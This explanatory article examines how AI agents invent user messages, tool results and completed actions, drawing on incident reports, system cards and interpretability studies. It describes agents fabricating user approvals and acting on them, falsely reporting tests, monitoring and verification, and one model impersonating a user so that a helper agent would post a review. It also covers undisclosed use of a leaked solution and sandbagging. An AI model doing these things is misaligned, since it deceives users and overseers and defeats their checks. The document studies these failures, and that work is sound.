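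However, matching replies don't prove that a model ignored the image. Asked what colour the banana in a photo is, a model will probably answer "yellow" whether it examines the photo or never receives it.

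## Invented user messages: when a model mistakes who said what

A model can also invent a message from the user. Users can easily check this, because they know what they typed. But an invented message can do more harm than an invented chart value, because an agent treats the user's messages as instructions and as permission to act.

### "That was your message"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and publish websites. By late January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer had let it work without asking for permission for about seven months. It then began to answer its own messages and attribute the answers to Dwyer.

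Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to preview an unfinished article and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and republished the article.

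In the second case, Claude was looking for cheap flights and hadn't covered every route. It asked whether to search again for the missing ones, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer. It wrote that this was enough, that $875 from Amsterdam to Johannesburg looked like the best deal, and that "I" would check the other routes by hand, which Dwyer had not promised to do.

In the case of the typos, Claude wrote a message on the user's behalf and later attributed it to the user. The second mistake, an error of speaker attribution, can happen without the first. An earlier user of Claude 3.7 complained that after a web search, the assistant's replies treated the results as something the user was showing it. The results were real, and the model was wrong only about who had supplied them.

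Claude asked whether the flight search was sufficient, which was a good way to establish common ground. But in Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, the evidence of acceptance has to come from the other person. Claude supplied the acceptance itself, so nothing had become common ground.

Other users had similar experiences. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) cites a Reddit thread in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", meaning a machine with a powerful AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given this instruction. Many readers responded that nobody should give an agent that much access, which Dwyer considers a separate issue. Tighter permissions would have kept the typos off the website, but Claude could still have been wrong about who called them intentional.

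### Agents with nobody at the keyboard

Dwyer was there to notice the invented messages, but agents that run for hours on their own may have nobody to correct them. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, describes agents that checked on AI training runs at intervals. Between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself an unprompted message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

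Anthropic found a similar invention while monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1. The model was supposed to count how many alerts in a row had received no response from a human. According to Anthropic, it reset the counter, claiming that a user had told it "well done Claude!" It had made up both the user's name and the praise. The counter was meant to show how long people had been silent, so the invented reply defeated its purpose.

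Anthropic puts the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's monitored responses. That rate covers a whole group of erratic but fairly harmless behaviours, such as slightly wrong web addresses, so invented praise must be rarer still. But an automated system found these cases and may have missed others. The rate is also an average over all responses, which makes it a poor guide to the risk for an agent that spends its time waiting for a human to reply.

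The same part of Anthropic's report also records words of approval that Fable 5.1 attributed to users who had never written them.

### How the software normally keeps the turns apart

Role markers open and close every message in the context, and the model continues from the one that opens the assistant's turn. That marker makes the assistant's words the likely continuation, but the model can still write the user's. Its pretraining data include interviews, film scripts and forum threads, where one speaker's words directly follow another's. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) point out in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* that post-training also uses text from both sides of a conversation.

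A stop rule normally prevents the model from writing the user's next turn. When the model produces the marker that ends its own message, the software stops generating text and waits for the user. Without this rule, the model could write a user message, reply to it and continue indefinitely.

But a rule that checks for a special marker won't detect ordinary words. If the model writes "Yes, go ahead" or "Human:" inside its own turn, no marker has closed that turn, so the rule doesn't make the software stop.

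Agents create another difficulty because their software often starts a new turn for the model when the user hasn't typed anything, for example when a background command finishes. The model then has to write something, and if its previous message ended with a question, one plausible continuation is an answer from the user.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested how well models write the user's side of a conversation. They gave 11 open-weight models a series of tasks and, after each model answered, had it write the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message was a genuine reaction to the answer.

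When the software always picked the most probable next word, most of the models hardly ever produced a genuine user reaction. They often repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. When it picked words more randomly, the rate of genuine reactions from Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0% to 22% on school maths problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on difficult science questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% on the maths problems. Larger models were not consistently better at producing genuine reactions, even though they solved more of the problems.

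How the assistant's message ended also affected what the model wrote as the user. In one example, the model GLM-4.7 had written a poem, and when the researchers let it continue as the user, it produced planning notes. When they added "What do you think?" to the end of the poem, it replied as the user that the poem was great but should have been at least 350 words long. Several of Claude Code's invented messages also followed a question.

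Claude was not among the models in this study. The researchers also opened the user's turn themselves, so their percentages measure how well models play the user when the software puts them in that position, not how often a model starts writing as the user during its own turn.

### Is the software or the model at fault?

Dwyer suspected that Claude Code, the harness that builds the model's context and runs its tools, was labelling some of Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. Others think the model writes the user messages itself. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

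| What to look at | If the software mislabels Claude's text | If the model writes the user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message | Like notes from Claude's reasoning | Like something a user would type |
| Its place in the record | Under the user's label | In the model's own turn |
| Other programs | No problem unless they have the same fault | Similar problems in several programs |
| "That was your message" | Claude correctly reads a wrong label | Claude is wrong about its own text |

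The wording fits the second account better. "Please deploy" and "That's enough, thanks!" sound like a person instructing an assistant, and a model has little reason to thank itself in its private reasoning.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Claude Conversation Log* (2026), the transcript of a March session in which a programmer known as nathell had Claude Opus 4.6 translate a program into another programming language. Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" (that is, save it in the project's history). The next five entries are labeled "User", but they are automatic notices that four background commands had stopped and a fifth had finished. The entry after those is "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress", under Claude's own label, and Claude then reports that it has committed the work.

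Claude therefore seems to have written the approval in its own turn, and the log labels it correctly. But the log gives the wrong speaker for the five notices. If the model received the same labels, its context contained five messages labeled as the user's, none of which answered its question.

Claude Code is not unusual in this. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for what agents receive, puts observations and tool results under the user role along with the user's input. A "user" label may therefore mean only that the text came from outside the model.

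A comment under *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes almost the same sequence. Claude asked whether to commit some work and update a file, a notice reported that a background agent had finished, and Claude wrote, "Yes, please commit." This time the user interrupted to object that they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed and said it would disregard the message, but it may not have recognized the mistake on its own, since the user had just pointed it out.

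Dwyer later reported doubts about the software explanation, because people had seen similar problems with other models and in other programs, including ChatGPT. Some of them had noticed that the trouble tended to start when a conversation neared the limit of the model's context. A nearly full context can't be necessary, because nathell's was only 23% full shortly after the invented approval. But it held 228,000 tokens by then, so the conversation's length could still have contributed.

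Another commenter on Young's post worried that a model could invent permission to take shortcuts. The flight search might fit this, since the invented message excused Claude from finishing the job. The commit fits less well, because Claude doesn't seem to have needed an excuse. It committed more work later in the same session without asking anyone.

In at least one program, both accounts were partly right. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a forum thread from May 2026, describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent, running on Opus 4.7, had offered a user three options. A message choosing option B then appeared, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around real messages, but the user hadn't sent it. The agent went ahead as if they had.

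Cursor's staff confirmed two faults:

- The program sometimes told the model that its reply had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the reply was complete.
- The model sometimes copied the tags from its prompt into its own reply, where they looked like the start of a new message from the user.

Together, the faults created a loop that used up the user's quota. The staff later wrote that the first problem was noticeably better in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the second.

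Claude Code also had a confirmed software fault that spring, but it began too late to explain the earlier cases. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic's account of the problem, describes a change made on 26 March that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Dwyer's first two cases date from January, and nathell's session took place ten days before the change.

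Developers can now label automatic notices more accurately. According to LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to language models, Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was the first model to accept messages with the "system" role in the middle of a conversation. yalindogusahin (2026), in *fix(llm/messages): normalize Claude Code in-conversation system messages*, notes that recent versions of Claude Code send reminders this way.

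If the old labels were a major cause, invented approvals should become rarer, though they may not disappear. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) lists a report from the model's first days that Opus 4.8 invented tool results "and even a user instruction" after some of its tool calls were cancelled. A better test would be to replay nathell's session many times, with the five notices under different labels, and count how often Claude approves its own request.

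### A mark for the model's own messages

Claude's later belief that Dwyer wrote the message about the typos needs a separate explanation, which depends on how models keep track of speakers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes tracking by content (a message's style and meaning) from tracking by structure (the markers). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models go by style when it conflicts with the markers. A model could therefore mistake text in the assistant's turn for a user message if it sounds like one.

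In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues looked inside models for a "self-index", a difference in internal activity that marks a message as the model's own and could prevent this confusion. They ask only whether models can tell their own messages from other people's, not whether models have experiences.

They tested 25 models with downloadable weights from 14 developers, using 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a page in a ledger. They put each text into a conversation three times, once as the assistant's message, once as the user's and once as the system's. The words were identical each time, so any difference in how the model handled them had to come from the role and its formatting.

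A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. We can think of such a list as a point in space and measure the distance between two of them. For each layer, Li and colleagues compared the three versions of a text using this ratio:

ratio for the assistant = distance between user and system versions ÷ average distance from the assistant version to the other two

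Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the assistant version is 10 units from each. The assistant's ratio is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If all three were equally far apart, it would be 1. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three in at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third carries it.

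Thirteen of the 25 models had one. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, it was present in all 64 layers and didn't fade from the beginning to the end of a message. The difference between the user and system versions halved over the same distance.

Li and colleagues then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "you" (the model), the user and the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for those messages than for either the user's or the system's. Every model that passed had a self-index.

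| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Self-index and recognition (7) | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3-Flash, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B |
| Self-index only (6) | GLM-4.6V-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, phi-4, Granite-4.1-30B, Granite-4.2-30B |
| Neither (12) | Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B, Seed-OSS-36B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, Moonlight-16B-A3B, Apertus-8B |

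If passing were unrelated to having a self-index, all seven models that passed would be among the thirteen with a self-index only about 0.4% of the time. But a model can pass without reliably claiming its own messages. EXAONE claimed only 17% of its own messages and at most 5% of the others, while gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of its own and none of the others.

The models without a self-index failed in different ways. Seed-OSS-36B never identified any message as its own, while Moonlight identified its own messages correctly 66% of the time but also mistook other messages for its own up to 59% of the time. The models in this group that could write out their reasoning before answering did no better when they did.

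### Removing the mark and putting it elsewhere

This correlation doesn't prove that models use the self-index to answer the question. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues changed the self-index in six of the models while they were running. They tested one, Qwen3.8-27B, both with and without written reasoning, which made seven set-ups in total.

1. For each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. A message's position along these directions gives its index coordinates.
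2. To remove the mark, they replaced the coordinates of the model's own message with those of the same text as a user's message.
3. To install it, they did the reverse and gave a user's message the coordinates of the model's own.

The words and the role markers stayed the same throughout. The table shows how often each model claimed to have written the message. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the effects Li and colleagues report.

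| Model | Its own message | User's message | Its own, mark removed | User's, mark installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 1% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 3% | 51% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 0% | 49% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

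Removal made every model disown nearly all of its messages. The effect of installation varied more, making gpt-oss-120b claim about half of the user's messages as its own but GLM-5.3-Flash hardly any.

After the edits, the models still answered correctly at least 93% of the time when asked to multiply two numbers or report the final number in the message, so the edits had not simply damaged them. Editing eight random directions instead changed the rate of claims by at most 15 percentage points.

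The same coordinates also affected what some models did when nobody asked who had written a message. In a guessing game, one player, the setter, picks a secret number and the other tries to guess it. A message in the conversation announced that its writer was the setter. The model should tell the user to start guessing if it wrote that message itself, and make a guess if the user wrote it, so it had to work out who the writer was.

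With one version of the instructions, gpt-oss-120b always acted as the setter when it had made the announcement, and never after the researchers removed the mark. Installing the mark in the user's announcement made gpt-oss-20b take over the setter's role in about 72% of games. The effects were often smaller, and removing the mark made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B when it answered without reasoning. MiMo and EXAONE couldn't be tested this way because, even without edits, they acted as the setter in nearly every trial game, whoever had made the announcement.

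As in the typo case, a model that loses track of who wrote a message can take the wrong action as well as give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, whose weights are not public. Their test measures whether a model registers the role that the conversation gives a message. It doesn't test memory of having written the message, since the model need not have written the text in the assistant's message. If Claude Code had labeled Claude's words "user", a model with a perfect self-index would still have told Dwyer, "that was your message". The mark could help only if the label was right, as it was for the approval in nathell's log.

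Which models lack a self-index also depends on the test. In the main version, the tested message opened the conversation, which is unusual for an assistant's message. When the tested message followed a user's request, 13 of 17 models had a self-index, and Gemma-4-31B, which had neither property in the main test, recognised its own messages.

Whether a model has a self-index seems to depend more on training than on architecture. Qwen3.8-27B has one, but the older Qwen3.6-27B, which shares its architecture, does not. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were no more likely to have one. Li and colleagues suspect that a self-index develops when models learn to work as agents, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from tool results and messages. They suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after such training, but have not done so.

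The way the software formats the conversation also affects whether a model recognizes its own messages. Qwen's standard format puts an empty reasoning block before each of the assistant's earlier messages. When the researchers left this block out and had Qwen3.8-27B answer without reasoning, the share of its own messages that it claimed fell from 79% to 10%, even though those messages were still marked "assistant".

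## Invented actions: reports of commands and tests that were never run

If an assistant writes "I've emailed Dana to confirm" but never sent an email, the log of its tool calls can reveal this, but few users read it. They usually believe the assistant for the same reason that Bob believes in Alice's sister in Stalnaker's example. People generally know what they have just done, so it seems natural to assume that an assistant does too.

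### The laptop o3 didn't have

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release. The model had no tools in these tests, so it could only write text. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues describe the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). Prompts from people and from AI agents produced more than 1,000 conversations. The researchers then used Docent, their software for searching and grouping large numbers of transcripts, to look for odd behaviour.

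Researchers found that o3 often claimed to have run code. In 71 conversations, it said it had run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and then copied the numbers into its answer. They also counted 352 cases in which it gave detailed justifications based on code it had supposedly run.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. When the user questioned the answer, o3 cited "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number was prime. Pressed further, it claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a mathematics library, and displayed the program's output and performance figures. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing mistake, and said it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch and couldn't get it back because it had already closed the program.

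Each excuse protected the original claim by adding another event that never happened. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, responded similarly when an employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist.

These counts don't show how often o3 invented actions in ordinary use, since many of the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also invented actions. In general, the reasoning models falsely claimed more often than OpenAI's GPT models that they had used a code tool.

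Transluce suggested several causes but did not test them. Some could affect any chat model. Human raters may reward a confident account of running code if they can't tell whether the model ran it, and a model may go along with a user who assumes it has tools. A model trained with tools may also act as if it has them when they are missing.

Two other suggestions apply specifically to reasoning models. The first is that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't do something, while pretending to run code might help it reach the right answer by making it work through the steps. The second concerns the private reasoning that these models write before each reply, which OpenAI's software removed from the context before the next turn. When the user asked how o3 had found its prime, the context still contained its earlier claim but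 not its reasoning, so the model had to make up an explanation.

Some developers now handle old reasoning differently. Young points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, older Claude models lose their reasoning from previous turns by default, while Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep it. Losing earlier reasoning may explain why o3 defended its claims so inventively, but it is a poor explanation for the inventions of Claude Opus 4.8, which normally keeps its reasoning.

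### When the results come back empty

Unlike o3 in Transluce's tests, Opus 4.8 had tools when it worked in Claude Code. Soon after its release, users began to report that it described results the tools had never returned. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, this often happened after a cancellation:

1. Claude asks for several things at once, such as reading two files and running a test.
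2. Claude Code starts all of these tool calls at the same time.
3. One of them fails, and the program cancels the others.
4. The cancelled calls return either nothing or a short notice of cancellation.
5. Claude has to write something next, and it sometimes writes the output it expected.

The invented result is often a success, such as a passed test or a saved file. Issue 63538 in Claude Code's public bug tracker also mentions an invented user instruction, and its title gives the trigger as a batch that is "partially cancelled / appears empty". The same gap could plausibly produce both invented results and invented instructions. The text after a tool request normally comes from a tool or the user, so a model that fills the gap with a likely continuation could imitate either one.

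Claude can also invent a result without first getting an empty one. Yurukusa (2026), in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, describes a flight search in which Claude announced a price of $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The real price was about $645, so the invented one was 38% too high. Some users reported that Claude recognised the habit, promised to stop, and did it again in the next turn.

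On 10 June, one user examined the raw log of a session and found no entry for a tool that Claude claimed to have used. Two days later, another reported that Claude had claimed to have published a software release and edited some files, again with no matching log entries. These cases are more convincing than most complaints about made-up answers because the log is a direct record of what the software did. But they don't show how common the problem is. Both come from summaries by Yurukusa, who sells a handbook of similar failures, so the summaries naturally focus on the most striking ones.

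Tools can also return part of a result. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) examined the notes that Claude Code makes when it shortens a long session, and found that when a command timed out, the notes sometimes recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. The command had run and produced that output, but the work was unfinished and might not have been saved.

### An attack that never happened

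The most detailed first-hand account is therealjhuber's *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. The author was building an app with two AI agents. Claude wrote the code, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it before it was merged into the project. In the early hours of 30 May, Claude asked for Codex's verdict and ordered the merge in the same batch of commands. The verdict was "blocked", but the merge had already gone ahead.

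Claude then began to invent things as it wrote up a correction.

| Time | What Claude wrote | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:37 | While it was editing a document, hidden text had tried to make it change a setting | There was no such text |
| 02:39 | It had made up the attack | A search had found no trace of one |
| 02:51 | The attack was in one of the reviewer's files, and how did the user want to proceed? | There was still no attack |
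| 02:53 | It had made up the attack | The user had asked whether it was real |
| 03:01 | A command had returned a long list of consecutive numbers | The command had returned an empty list |

The user believed the 02:51 message and chose to investigate the attack first. The last invention was in a handover document that the user had asked Claude to write without hallucinations. Claude noticed this one itself when it reread the document.

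The author suggests that the project's instructions made an attack easy to invent because they were full of warnings about such attacks. The session was also very long, and some tools had been returning nothing. These explanations are all plausible, but a single incident can't show which of them mattered. Claude also narrated most of the account, quoting from its own transcript. However, the user was present for the false question at 02:51 and had already acted on it.

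Claude retracted the claim but made it again twelve minutes later, in a different file. Both the false claim and the correction were still in the conversation, or had been very recently. If Claude had only got a fact about the file wrong, the first search should have settled it.

In tests before release, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 markedly more honest in agentic work than earlier models. But users reported that the problem went away when they switched back to Opus 4.7. Both could be true if the tests rarely included cancelled or empty results, but Yurukusa acknowledges having no controlled comparison of the two models.

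### "Are you actually babysitting?"

Anthropic's staff also encountered invented actions. The company's system card for Opus 4.8 describes five failures from a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions and labels two of them "Fabrication", which it defines as inventing key details the model never observed.

In the first, a user asked Claude to look after some pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This "babysitting", as the user called it, meant watching the automatic checks on each one and fixing any failures until the changes were ready to merge. A pull request is "green" if it has no problems and "red" if it has one. Claude could start other AI agents to help.

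| Turns | What Claude reported | What was going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1329–1330 | The user had found a real problem | Claude's "green" result was out of date because another change had since landed |
| 1384 | It had fixed the first pull request and was babysitting | At turn 1423, the user pointed out that it still wasn't green |
| 1426–1430 | Its babysitters kept going quiet, so it would do spot checks | The helper agents were stopping after one exchange |
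| 1463–1525 | The user was right, and it should have known | Its own memory file already contained a warning about this fault |
| 1526 | It was babysitting again | By turn 1682, it had found that it was reading the wrong source and missing failures |
| 2739–2740 | "Honestly — no" | The scheduled checks had lapsed several turns earlier, though its updates still said they were running |

Claude said it had been treating "agent spawned" as "agent watching". The helper had in fact started, so a program that searched the log for the start command would find it and might accept the claim. To catch the error, the program would have to check whether the helper was still working. The last claim had even less support, because Claude was repeating a line from its earlier updates after the checks had stopped.

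The user had to ask for evidence several times. In Clark and Brennan's terms, Claude's updates looked like the acknowledgements people use to show that things are on track, but they no longer matched the work they were supposed to describe.

In the other example, Claude did only part of a check. A researcher doubted project notes that said Claude Haiku 4.5 had written some transcripts, and asked for an investigation. Claude's helper agent couldn't confirm which model it was from the record it had been told to use, so it guessed Opus 4.7 and said it was uncertain. Claude checked some side details, left out the helper's warning, and told the researcher that the model was Opus 4.7 and that it had verified this itself. A colleague later confirmed that it was Haiku 4.5.

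Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate how Opus 4.8 falls short of a human researcher, so two cases out of 5,600 can't be used to estimate how often the model fabricates reports. Other false reports may have gone unnoticed.

### How often the final report is false

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer to giving a rate. An automatic classifier read samples of the models' reinforcement learning episodes, each one attempt at a training task, and flagged any episode in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done.

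Different models train on different tasks, so the fairest comparison uses only the tasks they shared.

| Model | Episodes flagged on shared tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

Anthropic designed the classifier for high precision by having it flag only clear-cut cases. An episode it flags is therefore very likely to contain a false report, but its recall is low, meaning it finds only a small share of all false reports.

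Suppose there are 100,000 episodes and 1,000 of them end in a false report. A strict classifier might flag 180, of which 171 really are false. Its precision is 171 ÷ 180, or 95%, but it has found only 17.1% of the false reports. Anyone who read the flagged rate as the true rate would think that 0.18% of the reports were false, when the real figure was 1%. With both measures, we can correct the count:

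true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Here that gives 0.18% × 0.95 ÷ 0.171, or 1%. Anthropic does not report its classifier's recall, so we can't correct the real numbers the same way.

A more lenient classifier wouldn't necessarily give a better estimate. If it caught 900 of the 1,000 false reports but also flagged 2,000 honest ones, the estimated rate would be 2.9%, and most of the flagged reports would be honest. When a behaviour is rare, even a small error rate on honest cases can produce more false positives than there are real cases.

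The strict count is still useful for comparing models, as long as the classifier catches about the same share of each model's false reports. On that assumption, Mythos 5.1 made false reports a little under a third as often as Opus 4.6. But if newer models make subtler false claims, the classifier will miss more of them and the improvement will look bigger than it is. The count also comes from training episodes, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. In Anthropic's separate behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models.

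A report that invents no actions can still mislead by leaving out where an answer came from. In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the project's files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user.

### Finding the first invented turn

Since the transcript contains the proof, another language model should be able to find the invention in it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested how well 14 models could do this. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, has one part on factual texts and another on agents.

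For the agent part, the researchers took real records of agents at work, including the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning, and the tools' results. They then had language models alter some of the records to insert one of three kinds of error:

- The agent makes up a premise while planning and acts on it.
- The agent makes up a tool or gives a tool the wrong input.
- The agent uses the right tool but misreports, leaves out or distorts the result.

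Each model had to judge whether a record contained a hallucination and, if so, name the earliest turn where one appeared. The researchers could check the answers automatically because they knew where they had inserted the error. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point for detection.

| Model | Detection, English | First turn, English | Detection, Chinese | First turn, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
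| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.2% | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 73.3% | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 71.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.6% | 46.1% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.8% | 54.3% | 49.9% | 52.0% |

The first-turn scores cover only records that contain a hallucination, so they can be higher than the detection scores. They are also hard to interpret alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best first-turn score of the 14 models in Chinese, but its detection score was below the 50% that a model would get on an evenly split test by always giving the same verdict.

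Even the best models missed the first invented turn in about a quarter of the English records. They did much better on factual texts, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection score was about 84% in both languages. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model can often check a factual text against what it learned in training. General knowledge isn't enough to determine whether an agent ran a particular test, so the detector has to compare each claim with the right part of a long record. The models almost never answered "uncertain" on the agent records, despite their frequent errors.

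The researchers also trained two smaller Qwen models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples. Both improved on HaluCheck but got worse on a different set of agent records, which suggests they had partly learned to recognise how the researchers altered the examples. Artificial hallucinations may differ from natural ones, though scores on HaluCheck correlated strongly with scores on natural hallucinations. There is no human score for comparison, and stronger models have come out since.

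Some of the failures in Claude Code are much easier to catch than these. If an agent claims to have run a particular command, an ordinary program can search the log for it without a language model. HaluCheck is closer to the Haiku transcripts, in which Claude had run some checks and a detector would have to recognize that they were the wrong ones.

### Error or deception?

An invented test result affects the common ground in the same way whatever its cause, because the user now accepts that a test took place. Preventing another does depend on the cause. If a model misreads an empty result as a success, a clearer message from the software may be enough, but that won't help if the model has correctly registered that no test took place and reports one anyway.

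A false report of an action is deception if the model registers that the action did not happen and reports it so that someone will believe it did. It is a grounding failure if the model treats the action as established when it isn't, as Claude did when it assumed that a helper was still watching. This definition of deception is more useful here than the broader one OpenAI used in its tests with missing charts, which counted any misrepresentation of the model's actions as deceptive.

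A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that a false report is deliberate. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. They argue that the model's reasoning in response to such requests frequently reveals intentional deception, whereas the same false claim from a model that doesn't write out its reasoning could be a hallucination or an attempt to please. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* notes that models in experiments have stated an intention to lie and then lied, but that this is rare.

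Anthropic found a fairly clear case in its monitoring of Fable 5.1. A helper agent had refused to post a code review because it had no direct instruction from a user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that an instruction at the start of a new session might pass as the user's. It then started a second helper and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had typed only "post". A safeguard blocked the command. Because Fable 5.1 had reasoned about what the false statement would achieve, it seems unlikely that it was confused about who wrote the review.

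Most false reports come with no such explanation, and a model may not write down everything that influences it, so Anthropic has also looked at models' internal activity, using a system that translates it into ordinary language. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and produced two versions of its strategy. The model had no way to run code, but it wrote in its testing notes, "In my runs v2 wins decisively". At those words, the translation of its internal activity included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

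This is better evidence of knowledge than o3's excuses, which a confused model could also have written. But the translation is also generated by a model, so it may be wrong, and Anthropic was looking at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. Knowing that the runs were invented also meets only half of the definition. The model might have wanted the user to trust version two, or it might have been completing a familiar kind of document, in which testing notes usually describe tests.

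In an opposite pattern from the same investigation, the model sometimes took an important step that nobody had asked for, and its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. If that reading is correct, the model was mistaken about the common ground and acted on that mistake. From the outside, an approval invented by mistake could look just like one invented deliberately.

Researchers can get evidence about a model's motives by changing its situation, without looking inside the model. *Why did my model do that?* applies this method to sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test. The researchers varied the prompts given to o3 and DeepSeek's R1 and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of the behaviour. They found little or no evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves. A commenter strongly disagreed about o3, citing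 more detailed experiments on whether its behaviour depended on the consequences.

The same approach would work for invented test results. A model that is merely confused should stop inventing them when the software's output clearly shows that the command was cancelled, whether or not the user can see the log. If the model's reports are false only when the user can't check them, confusion is no longer a good explanation.

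## Long conversations: false recall and inventions that persist

A model that works with a user for hours or weeks has to recall what the user has told it. It can misreport something the user said, recall something nobody said, or build on something it invented in an earlier reply.

### Where wrong answers come from

Suppose an assistant tells a user, "You said your meeting was at ten." This is wrong if the user said eleven, said ten about a dentist's appointment, or never mentioned a time, but it is a fabrication only in the last case.

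Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) traced wrong answers to their origins in roughly this way in *VoxMem*, a benchmark for models that take speech as input. Each question follows up to 20 minutes of audio from separate conversations, in which several people may share one assistant. Some questions depend only on the words, while others depend on who was speaking, how they sounded, or what was audible in the background.

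The histories also contain decoys. In one example, a user asks what they said about replacing a lamp. The answer is in a session with that user's voice, but someone else discusses replacing a lamp in another session. A model that searches only for mentions of lamps can easily pick the wrong session.

The tracing had three steps:

1. The researchers collected wrong answers from ten models on the longest histories. They left out refusals, empty replies and replies that broke off.
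2. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, read a transcript with notes about the voices and sounds. It recorded whether each answer came from a relevant session, from another session or from nowhere in the history.
3. Fixed rules turned these records into five classes.

| What went wrong | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't find or recognise the evidence | 1,161 | 52.5% |
| It attached real content to the wrong speaker, session or fact | 495 | 22.4% |
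| It gave a specific answer that no session supports | 327 | 14.8% |
| It found the evidence but miscounted or compared it wrongly | 185 | 8.4% |
| Gemini considered the answer equivalent to the correct one | 45 | 2.0% |

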